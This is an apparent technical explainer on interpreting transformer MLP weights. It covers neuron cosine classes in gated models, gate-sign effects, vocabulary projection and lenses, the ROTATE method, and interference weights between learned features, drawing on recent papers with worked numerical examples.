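To illustrate conditional enrichment, they imagine a neuron whose linear input and writing vectors both represent the word "review", and whose gate vector represents the prediction that a verb comes next. When the model predicts a verb, the neuron strengthens any evidence in the stream for or against "review", and otherwise it does little.

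The classification ignores cos(gate, in), so it can group neurons that read two directions with neurons that read one. For example, if the two reading vectors are perpendicular and the writing vector lies halfway between them, the writing vector has a cosine of 0.71 with both. Gerstner and Schütze count this as enrichment but label it "atypical" because the neuron reads two directions. Atypical neurons make up 236 of the 260 enrichment neurons in OLMo-7B.

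In every model, the median of cos(in, out) was positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last ones. In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of all neurons wrote to a direction that they also read, which covers every class except orthogonal output. In layers 7 to 11 the share was as high as 50%. More than 80% of these neurons were conditional enrichment neurons. The late layers had relatively few neurons that wrote to a direction they also read, and those were mostly proportional change and depletion neurons.

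The share of neurons in each class varied between models. In Yi-6B, conditional enrichment neurons made up 68% of the first layer. Their share then fell to almost zero before rising to about 25% per layer in layers 11 to 17. OLMo-1B had unusually many conditional depletion neurons, peaking at 17% in layer 9 of 16.

These percentages depend heavily on the threshold. For random directions at width 3072, a cosine of 0.5 is about 28 standard deviations from zero, so a neuron's cosine can fall well short of 0.5 and still be too far from zero to explain by chance. When Gerstner and Schütze plotted individual neurons, they found that many orthogonal output neurons belonged to clusters centred slightly above or below zero, with no cluster around zero itself. The medians don't depend on the threshold, so they are better evidence for the change from early to late layers.

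At the other extreme, cos(in, out) rarely came close to 1. Gurnee and colleagues likewise found that the cosines in GPT-2 stayed roughly between −0.8 and +0.8. At 0.8, 36% of the writing vector's squared length is perpendicular to the reading vector, so even the clearest amplifiers write partly in directions they don't read.

Gerstner and Schütze suggest that enrichment neurons in early-middle layers add related concepts to the stream, such as "Dublin" when it contains "Ireland". Earlier research had identified adding related concepts as a step in recalling facts. Gerstner and Schütze also suggest that depletion neurons in late layers remove information that is no longer useful for predicting the next token. They leave the ablation experiments that would test these hypotheses to future work.

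### Double checking, and the limits of reading meaning from cosines

In most of the neurons, the gate and linear input vectors were nearly perpendicular. But in the case studies, both vectors often responded to the same concept, which Gerstner and Schütze call double checking.

The earlier example of (1, 0) and (0, 1), which both resemble (1, 1), shows why this can be useful. A neuron that uses (1, 0) for both reading vectors can activate strongly whenever the first coordinate is large and positive, whatever the second is. If it instead uses (1, 0) for the gate and (0, 1) for the linear input, a strong positive activation requires both coordinates to be positive. This halves the region that activates the neuron positively, so the neuron detects the concept at (1, 1) more precisely. That may explain why conditional neurons are so much more common than unconditional ones.

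One neuron in OLMo-7B has a cosine of only −0.03 between its two reading vectors, but both respond to words such as "here", judging by the tokens Gerstner and Schütze decoded from them. The neuron promotes "there" and activates most strongly on the text "here or".

The same geometry can hide a relationship between what a neuron reads and what it writes. Another OLMo-7B neuron is classified as "orthogonal output" because its writing vector has low cosine similarity with both reading vectors. But "YouTube" is the top token for both reading vectors and nearly the bottom token for the writing vector, so the neuron suppresses the word it detects.

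A high cosine doesn't guarantee that the two vectors have the same meaning either, since they may represent different but related concepts. Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge that they took their main case studies from the last few layers and chose neurons they expected to be interpretable, so their interpretations may not apply to other neurons. They also present these interpretations only as possibilities.

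### When the gate is nearly closed

The effects in the table of classes are for an open gate. If $w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$ is slightly negative, the Swish output is negative too, and a neuron with a positive cos(in, out) weakens what it reads.

Suppose a neuron's linear input and writing vectors are the same unit vector u, and its gate vector is perpendicular to u. When the gate input is 3, Swish is 2.86 and the neuron strongly amplifies the component of the stream along u. When the gate input is −1, Swish is −0.27 and the neuron reduces that component. If the gate input is 3 on 5% of tokens and −1 on the rest, Swish averages −0.11, so the neuron weakens that component on average even though the cosine between its linear input and writing vectors is +1. If the gate input is 3 on 10% of tokens instead, the average is +0.04.

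Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, found that this happens on a large scale. They replaced the fixed reading vector with an effective one, which measures how a small change in the stream would change the neuron's activation. For a gated neuron, before allowing for normalisation, it is

$$u(x) = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,w_{\text{in}} + (w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\,\text{Swish}'(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,w_{\text{gate}}$$

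They averaged this vector over a sample of text and took its dot product with the writing vector. They call a neuron opposed if the result is negative. Unlike a cosine between weights, this measure requires running the model and depends on the text.

In the first MLP layer of OLMo-1B, the dot product between a neuron's linear input and writing vectors was negative for only about one neuron in 200, while the effective measure was negative for all but about one in 200. The weights alone would therefore give the wrong sign for the average behavior of nearly every neuron in that layer.

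The disagreement grew during training. After 4 billion tokens, the two measures had the same sign for 80% of neurons in the early layers, but by the end for only 17%. Over the same period, the share of neurons whose gates were closed on average rose from 18% to 84%. When Oh and colleagues left out the contributions from positions with a negative gate, the two measures agreed for 90% to 92% of neurons in every gated model. Random deletions of matched size didn't have this effect, which is good evidence that negative gates cause the disagreement.

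The right measure depends on the claim. The average counts every token equally, including the many on which the neuron does very little, while the weights give the sign for the rarer tokens on which the gate value is high. A claim about a neuron's strongest activations can rely on cos(in, out), but a claim about what a layer usually does to the residual stream also requires the gate values.

The weak negative values still matter, though. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports that zeroing only the negative inputs to certain neurons' activation functions sharply reduced scores on two grammar benchmarks and affected other tasks less. Gerstner and Schütze describe a depletion neuron in OLMo-7B that normally opposes the direction it reads, but reinforces the word "again" when the stream contains weak evidence for it, because Swish is then slightly negative. According to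 Oh and colleagues, *Weakening neurons*, a 2026 follow-up by Gerstner and other colleagues, agrees that a negative gate reverses the sign of an individual activation.

Even the effective sign doesn't determine a neuron's influence on the model's output. Oh and colleagues examined the 16 neurons with the largest effective dot products in each layer, and measured what the opposed ones did on real text:

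| Average effect of an opposed neuron | Ungated 405-million-parameter model | OLMo-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened the residual stream | 373 of 381 | 162 of 243 |
| Raised the logit of the actual next token, relative to other tokens | 167 of 381 | 177 of 243 |

In the ungated model, nearly all the opposed neurons removed something from the residual stream. In OLMo-1B, a third of them didn't, and most of them helped the model predict the correct token. An "eraser" in the residual stream therefore doesn't necessarily suppress the correct token.

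### Does GPT-2 show the opposite pattern?

Gerstner and Schütze contrast their results with those for GPT-2, which has ungated GELU neurons. In their reading, Gurnee and colleagues found depletion neurons mostly in GPT-2's earlier layers, whereas depletion in gated models appears mostly in later layers. Gerstner and Schütze conclude that gated models have a quite different internal structure.

In the text of the GPT-2 paper, Gurnee and colleagues make a narrower claim. They compared the cosine between each neuron's reading and writing vectors with how often its activation was positive, in two sizes of GPT-2 and in Pythia-160M. In almost all the neurons that were active very often, the two vectors were nearly opposite, and most of these neurons were in the first quarter of the network. That doesn't establish where most neurons with negative cosines are, because many of them could be active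 less often. Gurnee and colleagues listed the result among several findings they didn't fully understand.

#### Could preprocessing explain the difference?

Gurnee and colleagues folded and centred their weights. Gerstner and Schütze used TransformerLens, a software library that can do both, but they don't say whether they folded the gains. They say only that they leave normalisation parameters out of their description for simplicity. If they used the stored vectors, some of their cosines could have the wrong sign.

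However, the two OLMo models have no gains to fold, and their medians change from positive to negative just as they do in the other ten models. Oh and colleagues also found positive dot products for almost all neurons in OLMo-1B's first layer, and mostly negative ones from about a quarter of the way through the network. Unfolded gains therefore can't explain the pattern in gated models in general, though they could still have affected individual neurons or layers in the other families. OLMo's LayerNorm does subtract the mean, so centring could affect its dot products, but it would have to reverse most of the signs in a layer to remove the pattern.

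Preprocessing is a bigger concern for GPT-2. Oh and colleagues measured GPT-2 small layer by layer and found that the share of negative dot products rose with depth. This makes GPT-2 look more like the gated models than the contrast suggests. But they seem to have used the stored reading vectors, without folding in GPT-2's gains. Their result and that of Gurnee and colleagues also concern different sets of neurons, so both can be right. A fair comparison between GPT-2 and gated models would use the same statistic for both, such as the median folded and centred cosine in each layer.

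#### Could architecture explain it?

The best evidence on architecture comes from models that Oh and colleagues trained themselves. In their ungated models with 124 million and 405 million parameters, the cosine between weights and the effective measure had the same sign for 96% to 99% of neurons. When they trained SwiGLU models of the smaller size on the same kind of data, the two measures disagreed in the early layers, as in OLMo-1B. Gating therefore changes what a positive cosine between weights means.

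This makes the two architectures look more alike than their weights do. The early layers of OLMo-1B have positive cosines, but their mostly closed gates reverse the effect, so on average the neurons oppose what they read. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, the neurons with the largest effective dot products also mostly opposed what they read, and the sign was visible in their weights. This is especially clear for the very active neurons that Gurnee and colleagues described. Their inputs to GELU are usually positive, where GELU's slope is also positive, so a negative cosine means that they usually oppose what they read.

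Ungated models also differ among themselves. In the small GELU models that Oh and colleagues trained on web text, with 4 to 12 layers, most neurons in the first half of the network had negative dot products. The share with positive ones rose to between a quarter and a half in the later layers. GPT-2 small shows the reverse trend, so the training recipe or model size probably matters as well as the architecture.

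The length of training can also change the sign. In five copies of GPT-2 small trained from different random seeds, the strongest pairs in the first layer were mostly amplifying for about the first 100 billion tokens, then became mostly opposed. Most other layers changed sign much earlier, and each layer changed at about the same point in all five copies. The sign is therefore reproducible within one training recipe, but two models with the same architecture could have different signs in the same layer if their training stopped at different points.

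## Translating weights into vocabulary words

A cosine can tell an analyst that two weight vectors are alike, but not what either of them is about. To find out, researchers often multiply a weight vector by the unembedding and read the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. They call this vocabulary projection. For a writing vector w, the score of token t is

$$s_t = u_t \cdot w$$

where $u_t$ is the token's unembedding vector, with the final normalisation's gains folded in. When a neuron adds aw to the residual stream, it directly adds $a s_t$ to the token's logit, apart from the overall scaling in the final normalisation step.

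Unembedding vectors read from the residual stream, so $s_t$ is the dot product of a reading vector and a writing vector, and a change of basis does not alter it. However, its sign is less informative than one might expect.

### Why a positive score may not promote a token

The softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same vector β to every token's unembedding vector therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged. But it also adds β · w to every score, so the zero point of the scores is arbitrary.

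In an example with a three-token vocabulary, the writing vector is (1, 0) and the average unembedding vector is (4, 0). Centring subtracts this average from each token's unembedding vector.

| Token | Unembedding vector | Score | Cosine with (1, 0) | Centred vector | Centred score | Centred cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 3 | +0.95 | (−1, 1) | −1 | −0.71 |
| B | (5, 0) | 5 | +1 | (1, 0) | +1 | +1 |
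| C | (4, −1) | 4 | +0.97 | (0, −1) | 0 | 0 |

Although the uncentred scores are all positive, the neuron cannot promote all three tokens, because their probabilities add up to 1. If the tokens start out equally likely and the neuron adds (1, 0) to the stream, the probabilities of A, B and C become 9%, 67% and 24%.

C becomes less likely even though its centred score is zero. For a small addition, the logarithm of a token's probability changes in proportion to $s_t - \sum_j p_j s_j$, its score minus the average score weighted by the current probabilities, whereas centring subtracts the unweighted average. If the model were already almost certain of A, the same neuron would make C more likely. Only the differences between scores are fixed, so a centred score is best read as a comparison with the average token.

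The shift can't change the order of the tokens for a single writing vector, so the list of top tokens stays the same, but it can change the cosine between two decoded vectors. For example, the writing vectors (1, 0) and (1, 3) have a cosine of 0.32. Their scores for the three tokens, (3, 5, 4) and (6, 5, 1), have a cosine of 0.84 before centring and −0.19 after. The centred cosine is the Pearson correlation across the vocabulary, and it is the right measure here because subtracting the mean score removes the arbitrary shift.

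Software can make this choice without the analyst noticing. According to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), the TransformerLens library centres the unembedding by default, so its scores can have different signs from scores computed with the original model file. The shift can also be large. In the experiments of *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026), the mean logit diverged at high learning rates when nothing constrained it. Models such as Gemma 2 are an exception because they apply a nonlinear function to the logits before the softmax, so a constant shift changes the probabilities.

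### Choosing the matrix

For a reading vector r, the embedding matrix is a more natural choice than the unembedding. The model writes a token's embedding to the stream at the start, so the dot product of r with that embedding measures how strongly the neuron responds to the token, ignoring normalisation and anything that earlier layers have added. The unembedding vectors are themselves reading vectors, and the dot product of two reading vectors depends on the choice of inner product.

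GPT-2 and Gemma use the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, which is called weight tying. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 use two separate matrices, which can be very different. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compared each token's embedding with its unembedding vector in an untied version of OLMo-1B. The average cosine was 0.012. It rose to 0.440 after Procrustes alignment and 0.574 after fitting an unrestricted linear map. Two random matrices of that size would reach only about 0.17 and 0.20, so the two sets of vectors share some structure that can't be seen by comparing them in their raw coordinates. An analyst who decodes the same reading vector with both matrices could easily get two unrelated lists of words.

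Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, proposed decoding all of a transformer's weights into tokens, including those inside attention heads. They worked mostly with GPT-2 medium, which has tied embeddings, but they still had to choose how to decode the reading vectors. If U is the matrix whose rows are the unembedding vectors, the two options are

$$q_{\text{transpose}} = U r, \qquad q_{\text{pseudo-inverse}} = U (U^{\top} U)^{-1} r$$

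The names refer to the matrix that replaces an exact inverse of U, which doesn't exist because U isn't square. The pseudo-inverse version satisfies $r \cdot x = \sum_t q_t\,(u_t \cdot x)$ for every x, so it shows how one could calculate the neuron's input from the token scores of the stream. The transpose version shows how strongly the neuron responds to each token's own vector. Suppose that there are two tokens, with vectors (2, 0) and (0, 1), and that r = (1, 1):

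| Decoding | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Transpose | 2 | 1 |
| Pseudo-inverse | 0.5 | 1 |

The top token changes because the first token's vector is longer. The greater length makes the neuron respond more to that token, but also means its score needs a smaller coefficient in the sum.

The pseudo-inverse is mathematically neater because the result doesn't depend on the basis, but Dar and colleagues chose the transpose because people only read the top of a list of 50,000 tokens. They drew 300 random vectors, decoded them, set all but the 1,000 largest entries to zero, and checked how well the truncated lists reproduced the original dot products. The transpose scored 0.83 and the pseudo-inverse 0.10. For long lists the pattern reversed. In GPT-2 large, the pseudo-inverse usually did better but its results were erratic, so they still recommended the transpose as more predictable.

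This is a reasonable practical argument, but it shows only that the top of one list keeps more information than the top of the other, not that the tokens describe what the neuron does. A better sign is that a neuron's reading and writing vectors shared more of their top 100 tokens than shuffled pairs from the same layer did. The overlap was usually small, though, and reached 15% in only about 5% of neurons.

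### Similarities that appear only after decoding

Decoding can also reveal a similarity that raw coordinates hide. Since the scores of writing vectors don't depend on the basis, two separately trained networks with the same vocabulary can have comparable scores even if their coordinates are unrelated.

Dar and colleagues tested this on pairs of BERT models that differed only in their random seeds. They decoded each model's weight vectors with its own embedding matrix and computed the Pearson correlation, across the vocabulary, between every vector in one model and every vector in the other. They then averaged the absolute correlations for each pair of layers and found the one-to-one matching of layers that maximized the sum of these averages. For every type of weight, layers tended to match the layer with the same number in the other model. When they repeated the procedure on the raw vectors,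 the matching looked random.

Because the coordinates are arbitrary, the failure on raw vectors is expected and isn't evidence that the models differ. The success after decoding is harder to interpret. Multiplying by the embedding matrix stretches some directions much more than others, which makes even unrelated vectors more correlated. This alone can't explain why layers with the same number match, but a broad property that changes with depth, such as how strongly a layer's vectors favour common words, could explain it even if no individual neurons matched. Dar and colleagues also acknowledged that the theory doesn't strictly apply to BERT, because BERT has a nonlinear step before its output matrix.

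They also tried moving activations from one GPT-2 model into another through the vocabulary, this time using the pseudo-inverse because the result didn't need to be readable. The second model had been fine-tuned to classify film reviews. In three of 11 runs, the combined model reached about 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. So the shared vocabulary can transfer some usable information between models, but not reliably.

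### Why early layers are harder to decode

The score $u_t \cdot w$ correctly describes a neuron's direct effect on the logits, whatever layer the neuron is in. But in early layers, the direct effect may be a small part of what the neuron does, because dozens of later layers also use its output.

A similar problem affects the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and unembedding to the whole residual stream at an intermediate layer to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that intermediate activations may be organised very differently from those the output layer normally receives. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the top logit-lens tokens in early layers were mostly outside the 1,000 most common tokens. The paper suggests this is probably because most of the vocabulary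 is outside the top 1,000, in which case the lists look much like random draws from the vocabulary.

The tuned lens is meant to correct this by fitting a linear map for each layer that brings the decoded prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. Lopardo and colleagues found that even after this correction, the prediction at the input of the tied OLMo-1B was 9.2 bits from the final output, compared with 7.0 bits for the untied version. Tying therefore doesn't make early layers easier to decode into predictions, even though it puts the same matrix at both ends of the network.

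Another correction, the Jacobian lens, suits weight vectors better because it decodes directions. As *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) describes it, one computes the derivative of the final residual stream with respect to the stream at layer ℓ and averages it over many prompts and positions. With $\bar{J}_\ell$ for this average, the score is

$$s_t = u_t \cdot (\bar{J}_\ell\, w)$$

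This includes effects through later layers, at least on average and for small changes, but it requires running the model.

The correction may not always help. A LessWrong post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, compared how highly the plain logit lens and the Jacobian lens ranked the model's own next-token prediction. The logit lens ranked it higher in all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. This is weak evidence against the Jacobian lens, because the author, a self-described beginner, decoded activations rather than weights and estimated the derivatives from 30 text sequences and later 150, where the original work used about 1,000. But the post also cites earlier work that found the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. Dar and colleagues' results come mostly from GPT-2, so they may not fully carry over to other models.

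### Splitting a neuron into several lists

Even with the right matrix, one list of top tokens may not be enough, because many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Avrahamy and colleagues designed their method, ROTATE, for such neurons. It relies on the observation that neurons representing a single concept tend to have high kurtosis, meaning that they strongly affect the scores of a few tokens and have little effect on the rest. They compute kurtosis over the scores of all the tokens rather than the coordinates of the stream, so it doesn't depend on the basis. It doesn't depend on the unembedding shift either, because the formula subtracts the mean. Among neurons that earlier research had found to represent a single concept, the median kurtosis was higher than that of 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B.

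ROTATE looks for directions near a neuron's weight vector w that have this property:

1. Start with a random vector h and reflect w to get a new vector $v = \left(I - 2hh^{\top}/\|h\|^2\right) w$.
2. Adjust h by gradient descent to minimise the loss $L = -\lambda \log(1 + \text{Kurt}(Uv)) + 1 - \cos(v, w)$, where Kurt is the excess kurtosis. The first term rewards a few extreme scores, and the rest penalises moving away from w.
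3. Save v as a "vocabulary channel", and mask the tokens whose scores are far from the mean, so that the next run has to find something else.
4. Repeat 50 times.

Without masking, repeated runs kept finding nearly the same channel. Avrahamy and colleagues also mask some poorly trained tokens from the start, because their extreme vectors would otherwise attract the search.

Despite the name, each step uses a reflection, though a true rotation gave practically the same results. A reflection can turn w into any other vector of the same length, so the search covers every direction. Because the reflection changes w but leaves the unembedding fixed, it does not preserve the network's function. The resulting v is a new vector, and connecting it to the neuron requires separate evidence.

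#### How they tested the channels

The evaluation used 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. A language model described each channel from its top 50 tokens and some text that activated it. In the faithfulness test, a language model wrote 40 sentences that fitted the description and 40 that didn't, and the channel passed if the first set activated the neuron significantly more. The completeness test took texts that strongly activated the neuron and matched each one to the closest channel. A judge model then had to pick that channel's description from five options, the other four of which came from different neurons. The table compares ROTATE with the better of two baselines that use SAE features.

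| Model and layer | Faithfulness: ROTATE | SAE | Chance | Completeness: ROTATE | SAE | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Llama, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Gemma, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.20 |

Splitting the neuron's ordinary token list into groups of 50 did much worse, with faithfulness of 0.10 and completeness of 4% on 20 Gemma neurons.

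Removing a channel from a writing vector also changed the words the model generated when the vector was inserted into it. The channel's own tokens became 87% to 90% less frequent, whereas removing a different channel made them slightly more frequent.

Together, the 50 channels reproduced w with a cosine above 0.95, but this is less impressive because the loss keeps every channel fairly close to w. If 50 vectors each had a cosine of 0.4 with w and were otherwise random, their sum would also have a cosine of about 0.95 with w.

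### Could ROTATE find concepts in noise?

A method that searches for extreme token scores might find them whether or not the neuron has anything to do with those tokens. A rough calculation suggests that this is a real possibility. Gemma-2-2B has a width of 2,304 and about 256,000 tokens. Suppose that all the token vectors have the same length and point in random directions, and that w is random too. Mix w with the direction of a single token, giving the token's direction a weight of a:

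$$v = a\,\hat{u}_t + \sqrt{1 - a^2}\;\hat{w}$$

The hats mark vectors scaled to length 1. The chosen token's score is then about a√2304 = 48a standard deviations from the mean, which adds about (48a)⁴/256,000 to the kurtosis. The loss in the last column uses λ = 0.3, one of the three values Avrahamy and colleagues tried.

| Weight a on the token | Cosine with w | Excess kurtosis | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
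| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.3 | −0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 8.5 | −0.28 |
| 1 | 0 | 20.7 | +0.08 |

The loss is lower for a vector that points mostly toward an arbitrary token than for w itself, even though w is pure noise. Real token vectors come in clusters, such as "ride", "rides" and "riding", which would raise the kurtosis further. The calculation only compares losses, so it doesn't show how often gradient descent would end up at such a vector.

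Running ROTATE on random vectors or on an untrained model would show what the search produces from vectors without heavy tails, but Avrahamy and colleagues don't report doing either. They measured the kurtosis of ordinary writing vectors while OLMo-2-7B was training. It was near zero at the start and rose sharply early on, so the heavy tails in trained neurons are learned, which supports kurtosis as a signal.

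ROTATE found largely the same channels when run with four random seeds on 50 neurons, with an average cosine of 0.9 between matched channels. The search is therefore stable, but the channels could still be an artefact, because every run used the same unembedding, which could have led the search to the same tokens.

Another check measured where a channel's top 50 tokens rank in the neuron's own list. In a sample of 20 neurons, 97.1% of these tokens ranked outside the top 200, and the median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. Avrahamy and colleagues take this as evidence that ROTATE finds tokens that ordinary projection misses. But tokens unrelated to the neuron would also have a median rank near the middle of the list.

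The completeness test has a similar weakness. It selects the channel that best matches each text, so a varied enough set of channels could beat 20% even if none of them came from the neuron. Faithfulness is better evidence, because sentences written from a channel's description have to activate the neuron. But the description draws on texts that activate the channel, and each channel stays fairly close to w, so some of those texts would activate the neuron anyway. One could measure how much of the score comes from the search by rotating w at random, running ROTATE on the result, and testing those channels on the original neuron.

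## Measuring weights between learned features

Vocabulary projection multiplies a writing vector by the unembedding to find the tokens it affects. A similar multiplication connects one learned feature to another. If $d_s$ is the decoder vector of a source feature and $e_t$ is the encoder vector of a target feature in a later layer, the virtual weight between them is

$$V_{st} = e_t \cdot d_s$$

When the source has activation $a_s$, it adds $a_s V_{st}$ directly to the target's input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky et al., 2024) uses this to split a connection into a factor that depends on the input, $a_s$, and one that doesn't, $V_{st}$. The virtual weight leaves out any effect that passes through attention heads or other features.

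A virtual weight is the dot product of a reading vector and a writing vector, so changing the basis of the residual stream does not alter it. But rescaling a feature's encoder and decoder vectors can change the weight's size, as with ReLU neurons, so the size depends on the units of the features' activations.

A bigger problem is that two features can have a large virtual weight between them even if the connection never matters to the network.

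### Three features in two dimensions

A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. Networks seem to represent many more features than d, which is known as superposition, so some feature directions have to overlap. Reading along one feature's direction then also picks up any other active feature that overlaps with it, an effect called interference (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*).

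Suppose a network has to copy three features through a two-dimensional space. It can place their directions 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If it uses the same vectors for writing and reading, the virtual weights are

$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Copying requires only the three 1s, with zeros elsewhere, which is the identity matrix. But the identity matrix has rank 3, and a matrix that passes through two dimensions has rank at most 2, so the other six weights can't all be zero. Their values of −0.5 make the features appear to inhibit one another, although the task doesn't require inhibition.

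| Active features (each with value 1) | Inputs to the three outputs | Outputs after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The interference does no harm when only one feature is active, so a network can tolerate it if its features are rarely active together.

We can test whether a weight is necessary by setting it to zero. Removing the weight from the first feature to the second raises the second output from 0.5 to the correct value of 1 when both features are active, and doesn't make the output worse for any other combination. Removing a weight of 1 stops the network from copying the corresponding feature.

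The root mean square overlap between n unit vectors in d dimensions is at least $\sqrt{(n-d)/(d(n-1))}$, the same formula that gave the typical cosine between whitened tokens. The minimum is 0.5 for three vectors in two dimensions and 0.061 for 4,096 vectors in 256 dimensions, where each feature has an overlap with 4,095 others.

Some overlaps help the network instead of adding noise. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes networks in which features that tend to occur together have overlapping directions, so each one helps to reconstruct the others. A weight between two different features can therefore be useful even if the task is only to copy them.

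### Two definitions of an interference weight

In the preliminary note *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a larger version of this network to copy 100 features through 20 dimensions, with each feature active 2% of the time. They considered two definitions of interference.

The ideal-weight definition splits each observed weight into two parts:

$$U_{ij} = U_{ij}^{\text{ideal}} + U_{ij}^{\text{interference}}$$

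Roughly, the ideal weight is the one the network would have if it could train the weights between features directly, without squeezing them through a small space. The loss definition instead removes one weight at a time and measures what happens to the loss L:

$$\Delta L(U_{ij}) = L(\text{without } U_{ij}) - L(\text{with } U_{ij})$$

Under the loss definition, a weight is real if removing it raises the loss, and interference if removing it lowers the loss or makes no difference. This can disagree with the ideal-weight definition, where interference is the network's weight minus the ideal weight. If the ideal weight is 1 and the network's weight is 0.8, the interference is −0.2 under the ideal-weight definition, but the whole weight is real under the loss definition.

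Olah and colleagues mostly used the loss definition. When they trained a second network from a different random seed, the real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

In the copying task, size alone mostly separates real weights from interference. Separating them is harder in real language models, so Olah and colleagues built a second toy model that must compute y = ReLU(Ax + v) for 128 features through 16 dimensions. The matrix A consists of eight blocks, and only 10% of the entries within each block are nonzero. In this model, the real and interference weights overlap in size, so discarding small weights would remove some real connections and keep some interference.

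Olah and colleagues counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001, and tested how well several scores that are easier to compute identified those weights. These scores looked more promising when judged by the total loss effect of the weights they kept than by the number of real weights they found. Large models require a score that takes little computation because the number of virtual weights grows with the square of the number of features, so ten million features have 100 trillion ordered pairs.

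In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) replicated the second toy model, although they had to freeze its input matrix to get the same pattern of weights. They objected that removing weights one at a time ignores interactions between them. For example, if two weights cancel each other, removing either one changes the output, but removing both doesn't. Their method freezes the trained network and learns a score for each weight, so that the network still performs well with varying numbers of low-scoring weights switched off. It identified the real weights far better than the scores that take little compute, and keeping only its top-ranked weights gave a lower loss than keeping all the weights.

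### A small language model with 331 million virtual weights

In *Characterizing Interference Weights in a Tiny Language Model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) applied the loss definition to a transformer trained on English text and code. The model has one layer, a residual stream of width 256, four attention heads, 1,024 neurons and 2.9 million parameters in total. It has no normalisation layers, so there are no gains to fold, and each path through the model is a fixed product of matrices.

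They trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to stand in for the MLP, then multiplied out the weights between the model's 4,096 tokens, 1,024 positions, 4,096 features and 4,096 logits:

| Source | Target | Path | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens and positions | Logits | Direct | 21.0 million |
| Tokens and positions | Features | Direct | 21.0 million |
| Features | Logits | Direct | 16.8 million |
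| Tokens and positions | Logits | Through attention | 83.9 million |
| Tokens and positions | Features | Through attention | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of tokens or positions | Attention scores | Within each head | 104.9 million |

The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters. The transcoder's reconstruction error stays in the model as a separate correction, which gets no score.

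Each virtual weight then has two scores. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities. For a weight w that leads to the logit of token j, it is

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\right]$$

where s is the source's activation, $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to token j, and the average is over 537 million tokens of text. The result is in nats, the unit of the model's loss, so it doesn't depend on the units of the features' activations.

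A large weight can have a tiny effect if it leads to a token to which the model assigns a very low probability. With s = 1, a weight of 1 to a token with probability 0.3 scores 0.105, while a weight of 3 to a token with probability 0.0001 scores 0.00045, less than a two-hundredth as much.

Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when the weight is removed, which is ΔL from the toy model. At a single position in the text, removing a weight to the logit of token j changes the loss by

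$$\Delta \ell = \log\left(1 - p_j (1 - e^{-sw})\right) + \begin{cases} sw & \text{if } j \text{ is the correct next token} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If sw is positive, the logarithm is negative. A positive weight to a token that is never correct can therefore only do harm.

### A large weight that is only harmful

Turner and colleagues found such a weight while studying how the model completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE. The model has to predict "E" after the token "IN", but the largest direct weight from "IN" leads to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When they sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second, and the other top tokens were also plausible continuations in capitals.

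This is strong evidence of interference in a trained language model. Both ends of the connection are ordinary tokens, so an inaccurate transcoder can't be the cause. If this weight could have been trained directly, there would have been no reason to make it large. But other paths keep the probability of "utions" low, so the weight does little harm and training does little to correct it.

Among the weights from "IN" to the logits, size was only weakly related to helpfulness. The median weight was about a third the size of the largest, whereas the median effectiveness was 1/10,000 of the maximum. Effectiveness therefore separates the few influential weights from the rest much more sharply than size does.

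But effectiveness has no sign, so a weight can score highly because it does harm. One feature responds to word endings in French and other European languages, and its largest weights lead to Arabic-script tokens. Sorting by effectiveness moved those tokens down the list but left some of the most harmful weights among the helpful ones.

To see how common this is, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from all six groups. Some moderately effective weights were helpful and others were harmful, but the most effective were all helpful. In every group, the most effective helpful weight scored at least about ten times as high as any harmful one.

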